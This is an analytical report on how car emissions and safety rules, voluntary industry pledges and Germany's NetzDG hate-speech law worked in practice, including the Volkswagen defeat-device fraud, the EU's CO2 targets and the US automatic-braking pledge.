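Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated in a similar way with a larger engine. That engine cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution, and the software injected less of it on the road than in tests. Without the cheat, the car would have needed a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space, or more frequent servicing. Buyers would have noticed either change, but they could not see the extra nitrogen oxides.

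By 2012 some of Volkswagen's cars were breaking down. Engineers suspected that the software was misidentifying ordinary driving as a test and running the full emissions controls for too long, which strained the exhaust system. They added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

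### How researchers found the fraud

The EPA's own checks on used cars had not revealed the problem. The agency itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and the software in an older car could still recognise the pattern of a laboratory test.

The discovery came from a small project in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them over routes with varied driving conditions. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The third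 car, a BMW, generally met the standard.

A high reading on the road does not by itself prove fraud. Daniel Carder, who ran the university's research centre, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that emissions three or four times the laboratory level would not surprise the team. But a factor of 20 indicated the car was controlling its emissions differently. The centre later found emissions well above the standard in other makes too. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder measured Jeeps at 4 to 8 times the standard in urban and rural driving and Ram pickups at up to about 25 times on motorways.

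California's air regulator and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that left the defeat device in place. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models, without which Volkswagen could not sell them. In August 2015 an employee ignored instructions and told California officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

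The fraud covered about 585,000 cars in the United States, where Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties (Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). Worldwide, the company had put such software in 11 million diesels, and it has now paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the US, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* (2026). Cars in the US made up only about 5 per cent of the total, so the amount Volkswagen paid depended heavily on where it was caught.

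### European diesels on the road

Diesels were a niche product in America but made up about half of new car sales in Europe. More than one company's cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2014) collected measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, covering 6,400 kilometres. A year later, ICCT (2015) reported that new diesels in the EU emitted about seven times more nitrogen oxides on the road than manufacturers' figures suggested. It traced much of the gap to weaknesses in the official tests, which had also let real carbon dioxide emissions drift about 40 per cent above the official figures.

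Germany's Federal Environment Agency estimated in 2017 how much diesels emitted on German roads under each generation of EU limits:

| EU standard | Laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Average on the road (mg/km) | Road average as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 250 | 674 | 2.7 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 906 | 5.0 |
| Euro 6, before road testing | 80 | 507 | 6.3 |

Between Euro 4 and Euro 6, the limit fell by 68 per cent but road emissions fell by only 25 per cent. Road emissions actually rose under Euro 5, even though the limit was stricter. Manufacturers were complying only on paper, and on a very large scale, mostly without needing software as blatant as Volkswagen's.

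The European laboratory test lasted 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration, in a room at 20 to 30°C. Many manufacturers programmed their cars to reduce exhaust treatment in colder air, a setting known as a thermal window. They said this protected the engine, a purpose for which EU law allows an exception. But much of Europe is colder than 20°C for most of the year, so a car could treat its exhaust fully in the test and only partly in ordinary use, without checking whether it was being tested.

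### Testing on the road and the conformity factor

The EU responded with the Real Driving Emissions test, in which a car is driven in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway. A portable analyser attached to the tailpipe measures the concentration of nitrogen oxides and the flow of exhaust many times a minute, while a satellite receiver records the car's speed and position. Dividing the total mass of nitrogen oxides by the distance gives a figure in milligrams per kilometre. Traffic, hills and weather differ every time, so there is no fixed pattern for software to recognise.

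The test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. It did not hold cars to the laboratory limit itself. Legislators multiplied the limit by a conformity factor, which allowed for errors in the portable equipment and, at first, gave manufacturers time to adapt. The first factor was 2.1:

80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

A car that emitted 150 mg/km on the road would therefore pass, although that is nearly twice the laboratory limit. A car at the earlier German average of 507 mg/km would fail by a wide margin. The EU later reduced the factor to 1.43, which allows about 114 mg/km, and then to 1.1, which allows 88.

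Paris, Brussels and Madrid objected that the factor weakened a limit already set in law. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022, finding that the cities had no right to bring the case. Their reading of the law was reasonable, but in practice a limit of 168 mg/km on the road was far stricter than one of 80 mg/km that applied only in the laboratory.

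The cars improved quickly. In 2019 Germany's motoring association, the ADAC, reported that diesels approved under the new rules emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxides in its tests than previous Euro 6 models. A reduction of that size would cut the German road average from 507 mg/km to about 127 mg/km, comfortably within the first road limit. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of measurements.

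The road test can still miss pollution because it counts only trips within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style. Manufacturers know these ranges, so an engineer could relax a car's emission controls outside them. But the ranges cover much more everyday driving than the old laboratory schedule did.

### Did the legal requirement cause the cheating?

In one sense the limit caused the fraud, because a firm has no reason to cheat on a limit that does not exist. But cars would hardly have been cleaner without it. The worst of the West Virginia readings, 35 times a standard of 0.07 grams per mile, comes to about 2.5 grams per mile. An American car with no controls emitted about 3.5. At its worst, the fraud cancelled most of what decades of regulation had achieved for those cars, leaving them roughly as dirty as cars were under voluntary effort in the 1960s.

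American petrol cars faced the same Act and much the same laboratory test as diesels, yet their emissions fell on the road as well, and manufacturers left a margin below the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that firms treat a safeguard as a formality when the law imposes it. One important difference was that a catalytic converter suited a petrol engine well and at first even saved fuel, while cleaning a diesel's exhaust took up space, added servicing and strained components. Manufacturers were most tempted to cheat where compliance made the car worse in ways customers cared about.

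Europe's change of test in 2017 provides better evidence, because the legal limit stayed at 80 mg/km. Road emissions fell sharply once regulators measured them on the road. If the mandate had been the problem, changing the test should have made little difference. However, the comparison has no control group. The Volkswagen penalties frightened the whole industry at about the same time, and exhaust treatment was improving, so the new test cannot explain the whole drop.

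Weak enforcement made the predictable test more harmful. In 2011 the European Commission's own scientists published road measurements well above the limits. A working group was designing the road test before the Volkswagen fraud became public, but governments did not make the test binding until 2017. Manufacturers could also choose which country's authority approved a model, and the approval was valid throughout the EU. That gave national authorities a reason to be lenient, especially towards a large local employer. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

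The severity of the American limit may also have contributed. Volkswagen's managers thought they could not meet it at an acceptable price, much as Detroit's had in 1972. Carmakers there could say so in a public hearing and ask for another year. Volkswagen's honest options were to build a more expensive car or stay out of the market, and the BMW in the West Virginia study suggests that such a car was technically possible.

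A voluntary standard could have all of these weaknesses too. A company that advertised one and used the same published laboratory schedule to show that it complied would have the same opportunity to cheat, and probably less to fear if caught.

### Older diesels and the courts

The road test applies only to cars approved after it began, so it did not affect the diesels already sold. In 2023 the ICCT estimated that about 13 million diesels with extreme nitrogen oxide emissions were still on the road in the EU and the UK. Whether anyone must repair them or compensate their owners depends largely on what counts as a defeat device.

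The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "defeat device" broadly. In 2022 it ruled that a thermal window that ran the full exhaust treatment only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device. It said a manufacturer could rely on the engine-protection exception only to prevent sudden and serious damage, and never for a setting that would reduce the treatment for most of the year. In 2023 the court added that buyers could be entitled to compensation even if the manufacturer had only been negligent.

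England's High Court took a narrower view on 10 July 2026, in a case about 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that Judge Sara Cockerill held that the term covers only devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emission controls work differently when they sense the test. She rejected most of the main allegations. One of her adverse findings concerned a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, but she also found that the device had not made the emission controls less effective.

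Under the English definition, a car can legally pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory, as long as its software does not respond to the test. The definition covers what Volkswagen did but excludes much of the wider gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe. The manufacturers defend this distinction, arguing that emission controls may legitimately work differently in different conditions.

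The litigation involves about 1.6 million claimants, and the ruling also applies to roughly 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers. The claimants' lawyers said they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal (Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026)). The carmakers have asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, and the claimants have warned that their insurance might not cover the bill, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. The court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide the consequences of any breaches and whether any owners are entitled to damages.

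## Carmakers' own pledges on carbon dioxide and automatic braking

Carmakers did almost nothing about smog until the law forced them to, but they made public pledges on two later problems before any binding rule applied. The European industry promised in 1998 to cut carbon dioxide emissions but missed its target. In 2016, carmakers selling in the United States pledged to fit automatic emergency braking, and they kept that pledge.

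### The 1998 agreement on carbon dioxide

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. CORDIS's *Agreement on CO2 emissions from cars* puts the cut at about 25 per cent. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. A car's carbon dioxide emissions are almost proportional to the fuel it burns, so the industry was in effect promising to sell cars that burned less fuel.

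Companies faced no fine for missing the target, but the Commission was likely to propose a law if the industry failed, as WRI's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* told investors at the time. The target applied to the average of all members' cars, so a company could sell high-emission models and leave the reductions to others.

Average official emissions fell 15 per cent, from 186 g/km in 1995 to 158 in 2007, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. In 2008 the average was 154, still 14 g/km above the target. Some of the progress came from selling more diesels, which use less fuel than petrol cars but emit more nitrogen oxides, making city air worse.

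In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a binding limit. The official average fell by just under 2 grams a year from 2001 to 2007, and by 5 grams in 2008. The threat of regulation seems to have had more effect once it was imminent.

### The binding limit and the gap between test and road

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a target of 130 g/km for the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 g/km from 2020. Each manufacturer had its own target, which was looser for those that sold heavier cars, and had to pay a fine if it missed it. At first the fine was €5 per car for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019 every gram cost €95. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by three grams would have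 owed €45 million under the early scale and €285 million under the later one.

Official emissions then fell by almost 4 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent. The industry reached 130 g/km two years early, and the 2015 average was 119.6 g/km, according to the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016).

These figures came from the same gentle laboratory test that European diesels passed while polluting heavily on the road. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2016), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared them with the fuel that about a million cars had actually used, drawing on drivers' logs, company fuel cards and magazine tests. New cars emitted about 9 per cent more than their official figure in 2001 and 42 per cent more in 2015. Applying those gaps to the official averages gives an estimate of emissions on the road:

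2001: 170 × 1.09 ≈ 185 g/km

2015: 120 × 1.42 ≈ 170 g/km

Real emissions therefore fell by about 8 per cent, while official emissions fell by 29 per cent. The estimate does not depend much on the exact gaps. In a 2026 study, the same research group, the ICCT, revised the gaps to 4 per cent in 2001 and 37 per cent in 2016, which gives a real fall of about 9 per cent.

A year-by-year series in Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), a later edition of *From Laboratory to Road*, suggests that the law had a substantial effect and that the pledge would not have done as well. Its estimates of road emissions use the gap recorded by users of one German fuel-logging website, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

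| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated road average (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2008 (pledge due) | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2015 (130 g/km limit fully in force) | 120 | 164 | 37% |

On-road emissions fell by about 2 per cent in the last seven years of the pledge and by about 8 per cent in the next seven, under the mandate. The mandate achieved less than it was meant to, but the fall was still between three and four times as large as under the pledge. The comparison is slightly unfair to the pledge, because more than half of the fall in official emissions between 1995 and 2007 came before 2001, and there is no estimate of the gap between official and on-road emissions for those years.

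The gap also more than doubled while the target was still voluntary. Carmakers had a reason to look good in the test once they had a target, whether or not missing it was illegal, and the fines made that reason much stronger.

Most of the methods were legal or close to it, unlike Volkswagen's defeat device. Before a laboratory test, engineers measure how much a car resists motion so that they can set the test rollers to match the road. Manufacturers supplied these measurements themselves, and independent testers who repeated them got higher values. Manufacturers also used every tolerance the test procedure allowed. Technology accounts for a smaller part of the gap. For example, air conditioning is off during the test, and systems that stop the engine at red lights save more fuel during the test than in ordinary driving.

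### What the law achieved on the road

High fuel prices and the recession of 2008 could also have pushed buyers towards smaller cars. Mathias Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, separated these influences using sales data from 1998 to 2011. Official emissions fell by 14 per cent after the EU announced the limit because fuel-saving technology seemed to improve twice as fast as before, not because prices changed or buyers moved to smaller cars. Only 30 per cent of the extra improvement showed up on the road, and Reynaert attributes the rest to carmakers gaming the test. By this estimate, the law cut actual emissions by 5 per cent, against a target of 18 per cent.

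Reynaert finds that the law did more harm than good, counting only the emissions saved and the costs to buyers and firms. Adding other benefits, such as less local pollution and fewer accidents, makes the balance slightly positive. Stricter testing would have raised car prices further but saved enough extra carbon dioxide to make the law clearly worthwhile. Reynaert also estimates that a single target for all manufacturers, without the allowance for heavy cars, would have cut real emissions by 11 per cent. Germany, whose companies make heavy cars, had lobbied for a generous allowance, while France and Italy had opposed one.

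Since 2021 new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, analysed the readings from nearly 8 million cars and combined them with older records:

| Period | Official fall | Estimated fall on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | 26% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | 28% | 15% |
| 2018–2023, without zero-emission cars | 16% | 1% |

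The last row shows how much of the improvement came from electric cars. A battery car has no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road, so a manufacturer gains nothing by tuning it for the test. These figures leave out any carbon dioxide that power stations emit to charge it. The legal targets gave companies a strong reason to sell battery cars, though governments also subsidised the cars.

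A more realistic laboratory test, introduced from 2017, narrowed the gap between official and actual emissions for petrol and diesel cars. The gap has since begun to widen again, reaching 19 per cent for cars registered in 2023, as measured by their fuel meters. Plug-in hybrids have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on electricity far more than they do. A company can therefore move closer to its legal target by selling plug-in hybrids whose owners seldom charge them.

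### How long the legal limits lasted

One argument for mandates is that firms cannot drop them when they become expensive. Governments can, though, and recently several have.

In July 2025, the US Congress cut the penalty for missing fuel-economy standards to zero, though the standards remained law. In December 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed weakening the standards from about 50 miles per gallon in 2031 to about 34.5. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles, which had applied since the 2012 models. It withdrew the legal basis for the limits, its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

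The EU has loosened its carbon dioxide limits but has not abolished them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *CO2 emissions in cars* reports that manufacturers had to meet a stricter target in 2025, but a change to the law lets them average their results over 2025, 2026 and 2027. A company that missed the target in 2025 can therefore make up for it later.

The larger dispute is over 2035, when existing law would require new cars to emit no carbon dioxide. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90 per cent cut from 2021 levels instead, with credits for things such as low-carbon steel to offset the rest (Akin Gump, *Steering Toward 2035*, 2025). In November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 to lower the figure to 87.5 per cent (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Durán reported that the Parliament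 planned a further vote in December (*Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, 2026).

The EU began to correct its CO₂ test's assumptions about plug-in hybrids in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. That would weaken the CO₂ limit in practice without changing the number in the law.

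Even so, some of the effect outlasts a repeal. Cars already on the road keep their more efficient engines, and a company that has built a battery factory has a reason to go on using it.

### The 2016 pledge on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both to watch the road ahead. If a collision is imminent and the driver does not react, the car brakes by itself. In March 2016, 20 companies that together sold more than 99 per cent of new cars in the United States promised to make the system standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, negotiated the pledge and published each company's progress every year.

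By the end of 2023, all 20 carmakers had fitted automatic braking to at least 95 per cent of the light vehicles they made for the American market. Few voluntary programmes have come close to that level of adoption.

The pledge set a low standard for automatic braking. In the main test, a car drives toward a stationary target, first at 12 miles per hour and then at 25. It passes if the system cuts its speed by 10 miles per hour in either run, or by 5 in both. A car could hit the target at 15 miles per hour and still pass. The systems did not have to detect pedestrians.

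Most systems were much better than the minimum. An Insurance Institute study of police-reported crashes found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles half as often as the same models without them. A partnership through which carmakers and NHTSA share data found a similar reduction in records of 98 million vehicles. The reduction was 46 per cent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for models from 2021 to 2023, so the technology seems to have kept improving.

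Some of the early benefit may be a selection effect, because automatic braking was often an optional extra and cautious drivers may have been more likely to pay for it. But the technology acts directly to prevent crashes, and studies using different methods have found effects of roughly the same size.

Most rear-end collisions are minor, so halving them does not halve road deaths. The partnership found a reduction of only 9 per cent in collisions with pedestrians, who are much more likely to die when a car hits them. The Insurance Institute found a larger benefit in daylight and on lit streets but none on unlit roads at night. The pledge also applied only to new vehicles, and the average American car is more than 12 years old.

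### The federal braking rule

Consumer groups had asked NHTSA to make automatic braking compulsory. The agency refused in January 2017, partly because it already had the pledge. This is some evidence that a voluntary programme can delay a mandate, though not permanently in this case. Congress ordered the agency to write a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029.

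The rule requires far more than the pledge. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians by day and at night. Stopping from 62 miles per hour requires a car to shed nearly ten times as much energy as slowing from 25 to 15, because its kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. NHTSA expects the rule to save 362 lives a year, according to Carscoops. That is just under 1 per cent of American road deaths, on top of whatever the pledge has already prevented.

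Toyota, Volkswagen and the industry's main lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its automatic braking rule, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency granted some of the requests in November 2024 but kept the no-contact requirement. The Alliance sued in January 2025. Its press release announcing the lawsuit, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), called automatic braking a "game-changing safety technology", so the Alliance was objecting to the level of performance the rule required. Its president had called the requirement "practically impossible", as Noble reports in *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*.

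The objection has some merit. The industry pointed out that only one of the vehicles in NHTSA's tests had met the stopping requirement. A system that brakes hard enough to avoid every collision at motorway speed may also brake more often when nothing is in the way. But Detroit's carmakers also called the catalytic converter impossible shortly before fitting it to most of their cars, and companies had five years to prepare for this rule.

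*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the lawsuit and a freeze imposed by the Trump administration had left the rule "in limbo" in April 2026. NHTSA's 2026 agenda includes plans to change both the deadline and the tests, according to the law firm Sidley. The rule may therefore never apply in its original form. Even if it does, the pledge will have put basic automatic braking in nearly all new cars seven years earlier.

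A mandate can take effect faster than that, as Europe's did. EU law has required automatic braking on newly approved models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024, less than two years after the American pledge's deadline of September 2022. The EU has also extended the requirement to include detecting pedestrians and cyclists.

### Why carmakers kept one pledge and missed the other

Automatic braking was relatively cheap because it relies mainly on sensors and software, and carmakers were already fitting the same sensors for features such as adaptive cruise control. Cutting fuel use by 25 per cent required new engines, or persuading customers to buy smaller cars. The companies may also have promised something they largely expected to do anyway. If so, the pledge helped speed up the adoption of automatic braking, but some of the systems would have been installed without it.

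The braking pledge also gave buyers more of what they wanted than the carbon dioxide pledge did. Drivers can easily see the value of a car that brakes before a crash. Fuel-efficient cars save their owners money, but many Europeans preferred to use the gains in efficiency for heavier and more powerful cars, and most of the climate benefit went to other people.

Public ratings turned that interest in safety into competition between brands. The Insurance Institute, a private body, had been rating automatic braking since 2013 and made it a condition of its top safety award. In 2024, while the federal rule was stalled, it introduced a harder test at 31 to 43 miles per hour, and only three of the first ten small SUVs tested did well. Carmakers could still choose to accept a poor rating.

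Both pledges were easy to check. Anyone could see whether the European industry had reached 140 g/km, because the EU published the average every year, but that figure didn't measure how much fuel the cars used on the road. The braking pledge set a target for each company and counted equipment that a car either had or didn't have. Carmakers could have tuned their cars for the braking test too, since it was run at two low speeds, but customers would notice a car that failed to brake.

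The threat of regulation does not explain the difference. It was explicit in Europe, where carmakers missed their target, and fairly weak in the United States, where NHTSA rejected a mandate within a year of the pledge. Threats may still help, since European carmakers sped up once a law was on its way. But the two cases suggest that carmakers are more likely to keep a pledge when they can afford the measure and customers value it than when they face a threat of regulation ten years away.

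### Which carmakers went beyond the test

Carmakers can also respond very differently to the same mandate. UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard* describes research by Jane Wu, who studies corporate strategy at UCLA, on a federal side-impact rule introduced in 1994. To comply, a car had to protect a crash-test dummy modelled on an average man of the mid-1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. Nobody tested how well the car protected people of other sizes.

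Wu analysed more than 29,000 real crashes between 1991 and 2007 and compared people close to the dummy's height and weight with everyone else. After the rule took effect, the risk of death fell by about 72 per cent for people of the dummy's size and by about 41 per cent for others. The rule thus saved many lives among people of other sizes, but companies had given the most protection to people of the dummy's size.

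To find out which companies did more, Wu looked at whether each company, before the rule, fixed known safety problems without waiting for the government to order a recall. Wu also looked at how often the company's patents from that period cited research on measurement and testing. Frequent citations suggest that a company had the skill to test for more than one body type.

| Carmakers | Fall in deaths, people of the dummy's size | Fall in deaths, other people |
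|---|---|---|
| Strong on both safety and testing | About 54% across all sizes | About 54% across all sizes |
| Weak on both | About 63% | No statistically significant fall |

The weaker companies had not cheated, and their cars did protect people like the dummy. These companies relied on extra steel and padding, which added about 39 pounds to a car and cut its fuel economy by roughly 1 mile per gallon. Companies with more testing expertise tended to avoid the extra weight by using lighter materials.

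All these companies faced the same rule, so the mandate alone cannot explain why some did only the minimum. Wu's results suggest that a company's commitment to safety determines much of what it does beyond the measured requirement, if it also has the expertise. But companies with both commitment and expertise may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the kind of customers they attracted. There could also be a modest benefit even where a result is not statistically significant.

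Regulators can change a test to influence companies that design only to pass it. In November 2025, the US Transportation Department approved a crash dummy modelled on a woman's body, four decades after safety officials learned that men's and women's bodies respond differently in a crash. It is not yet clear how widely the dummy will be used.

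## Removing illegal and hateful posts: German law, EU codes and platform policy

Unlike carmakers, who control what they build, social media companies have to deal with posts that other people write, and someone has to judge whether each post is illegal. Germany first asked the companies to remove illegal hate speech voluntarily, then passed a law in 2017 requiring it. The EU relied on a voluntary code for several more years before its own law took effect. Researchers have therefore studied the same companies under both approaches.

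### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Hate speech spread on German social media as more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, first negotiated with Facebook, Google and Twitter, which agreed to make reporting easier and to remove most illegal posts within 24 hours of a report.

Maas then had a youth-protection body, Jugendschutz.net, test whether they did so. It reported about 200 illegal posts on each platform. YouTube removed 90 per cent of them, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent (Echikson and Knodt, *Germany’s NetzDG*, 2018). Critics questioned the test's methods, but Maas concluded that only a law would work. The three companies had made the same promise under the same threat of regulation, so the threat does not explain why YouTube did so much better than Twitter.

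Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a user complained, a company had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post and usually seven days to decide on a less obvious case. A company that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report on them every six months. Fines of up to €50 million applied from January 2018, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019).

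The companies risked a fine only for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision. They did not have to look for illegal posts themselves. An early draft of the law would have required them to stop users from uploading deleted posts again, but legislators dropped that duty after the industry objected.

### How the platforms complied

The first reports covered January to June 2018:

| Platform | Complaints or posts reported | Posts removed | Share removed |
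|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 | 27% |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 | 11% |

Facebook's total was so low because it put its NetzDG complaint form in the Help Center, while YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to the menu beside each post. Most people who wanted to report a Facebook post used the ordinary button instead, and Facebook left those reports out of its count. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing an incomplete report. A later version of Andres and Slivko's *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021) gives the fine as €5 million.

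All three companies also dealt with most illegal posts under their own rules. Meta (2023) explains that Facebook first checks a reported post against its Community Standards and removes it if it breaks them. If the post breaks only German law, Facebook may block it in Germany. Echikson and Knodt point out that this order suits the companies, because removing a post under their own rules does not expose them to liability under the law.

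The law's effect is hard to see in the companies' figures. If Facebook enforces its own rules more strictly because it fears a German fine, the resulting removals look voluntary. Twitter told researchers that the law had not increased its deletions, since its rules already covered most of the same offences.

The regulator applied little pressure. It had expected 25,000 notifications a year from users whose complaints a platform had ignored, and about 500 proceedings. In the first year it received 704 notifications. In 2022 it fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million for having no proper reporting tool and no legal representative in Germany (Counter Extremism Project's *Germany Fines Telegram For Failing To Comply With Online Content Moderation Law*). Like Facebook's fine, this was for procedural failures, not for leaving illegal posts online.

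### Hateful tweets before and after the law

Andres and Slivko tested Twitter's claim by comparing Germany with Austria, where people also write in German and Twitter's rules were the same, but NetzDG did not apply. They studied 602 users in Germany who followed the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and 735 users outside Germany, mostly in Austria, who followed its Austrian counterpart. The sample contained about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, posted from 18 months before the law took effect to 18 months after.

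They scored each tweet with Perspective, Google software that estimates from 0 to 100 how likely a text is to be abusive in various ways. Relative to the Austrian group, the German users' score for attacks on a person's identity fell by 2.6 points, from a mean of 57. Their score for severe toxicity fell by 1.9 points, from a mean of 30. The score for threats did not change significantly. The number of tweets that were very likely to be identity attacks fell by 11 per cent, or about one per user every three months.

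These effects are modest, and part of the gap opened because toxicity rose in the Austrian comparison group. Average toxicity fell from 45.4 to 42.0 in German tweets and rose from 40.3 to 42.8 in the comparison group. If something particular to Austrian politics caused that rise, the study overstates the law's effect.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) instead makes a comparison within Germany, between users whom the law should have affected strongly and everyone else. It uses tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee". Toxicity fell by 19 per cent among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, and by about 5 per cent among AfD followers.

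The smaller figure is more trustworthy. People chosen for extreme behaviour in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, so the most toxic users' scores would probably have fallen somewhat even without the law. The AfD comparison mostly avoids this problem because it selects users by the party they followed. Its result is also close to what Andres and Slivko found with a different control group.

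Neither study can fully separate deletion by Twitter from self-censorship by users, because the researchers could collect only tweets that were still online. The average would fall whether Twitter removed the worst tweets or users wrote milder ones. Andres and Slivko think self-censorship was the main cause.

Some far-right campaigners seem to have adapted to the law. ISD's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* describes a study of 1.6 million far-right posts from February 2017 to February 2018. Openly racist, anti-Muslim and antisemitic posts became less common after the law took effect, but posts from coordinated far-right campaigns rose from about 90,000 to 300,000 a month. The study had no control group and covered only a few months under the law, so it cannot show that the law caused either change.

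### Attacks on refugees

Removing posts is only a means of reducing harm, but few studies of moderation measure anything beyond the number of posts. Jiménez Durán and colleagues examined offline harm, using records of 10,080 incidents against refugees in Germany. Most involved damage to refugees' homes, and nearly 1,700 were assaults.

The law covered every German town at once, so the researchers compared changes in the number of incidents across about 4,500 municipalities with different levels of exposure to it. They measured exposure by finding where people who interacted with the AfD's Facebook page lived, reasoning that stricter moderation should matter most in places with many of them.

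Incidents followed similar trends in places with many and few AfD Facebook users before the law, but fell more in places with many users afterwards. A municipality one standard deviation above the average in AfD users per head had about 1 per cent fewer incidents than it otherwise would have had. The percentage is uncertain because most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters, and the study's statistical scale does not convert precisely into percentages with so many zeros.

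The researchers argue that the end of the refugee crisis does not explain the decline, because arrivals had slowed more than a year earlier and incidents fell more where the AfD was more active on Facebook. Once the analysis accounted for Facebook use, places with a high AfD vote saw incidents rise relative to others. It is hard to imagine another cause that would reduce violence where the party had many online followers but not where it had many voters.

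The effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one, although the records gave the number of attackers in only 9 per cent of cases. Surveys of the same people in 2016 and 2018 found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The law may therefore have made attacks harder to organise but not reduced people's hostility.

A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggests that Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than it would have had without the law. This figure is less certain, since countries define and record hate crimes differently and Germany's refugee crisis was unusual.

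### Why most hateful tweets stayed online

A much larger study suggests that the law made little difference. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, started with every public tweet from 21 September 2022. Native speakers read a sample of 540,000 and marked those that broke Twitter's own rules on hate. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate, and the removal rate in German was no higher than in languages without a comparable law.

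Twitter did moderate other kinds of content, so a general failure to moderate does not explain the low rate. Once the researchers accounted for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as ordinary ones. Scams drive away users and advertisers, whereas divisive posts can keep people reading, so Twitter had more commercial reason to act on scams.

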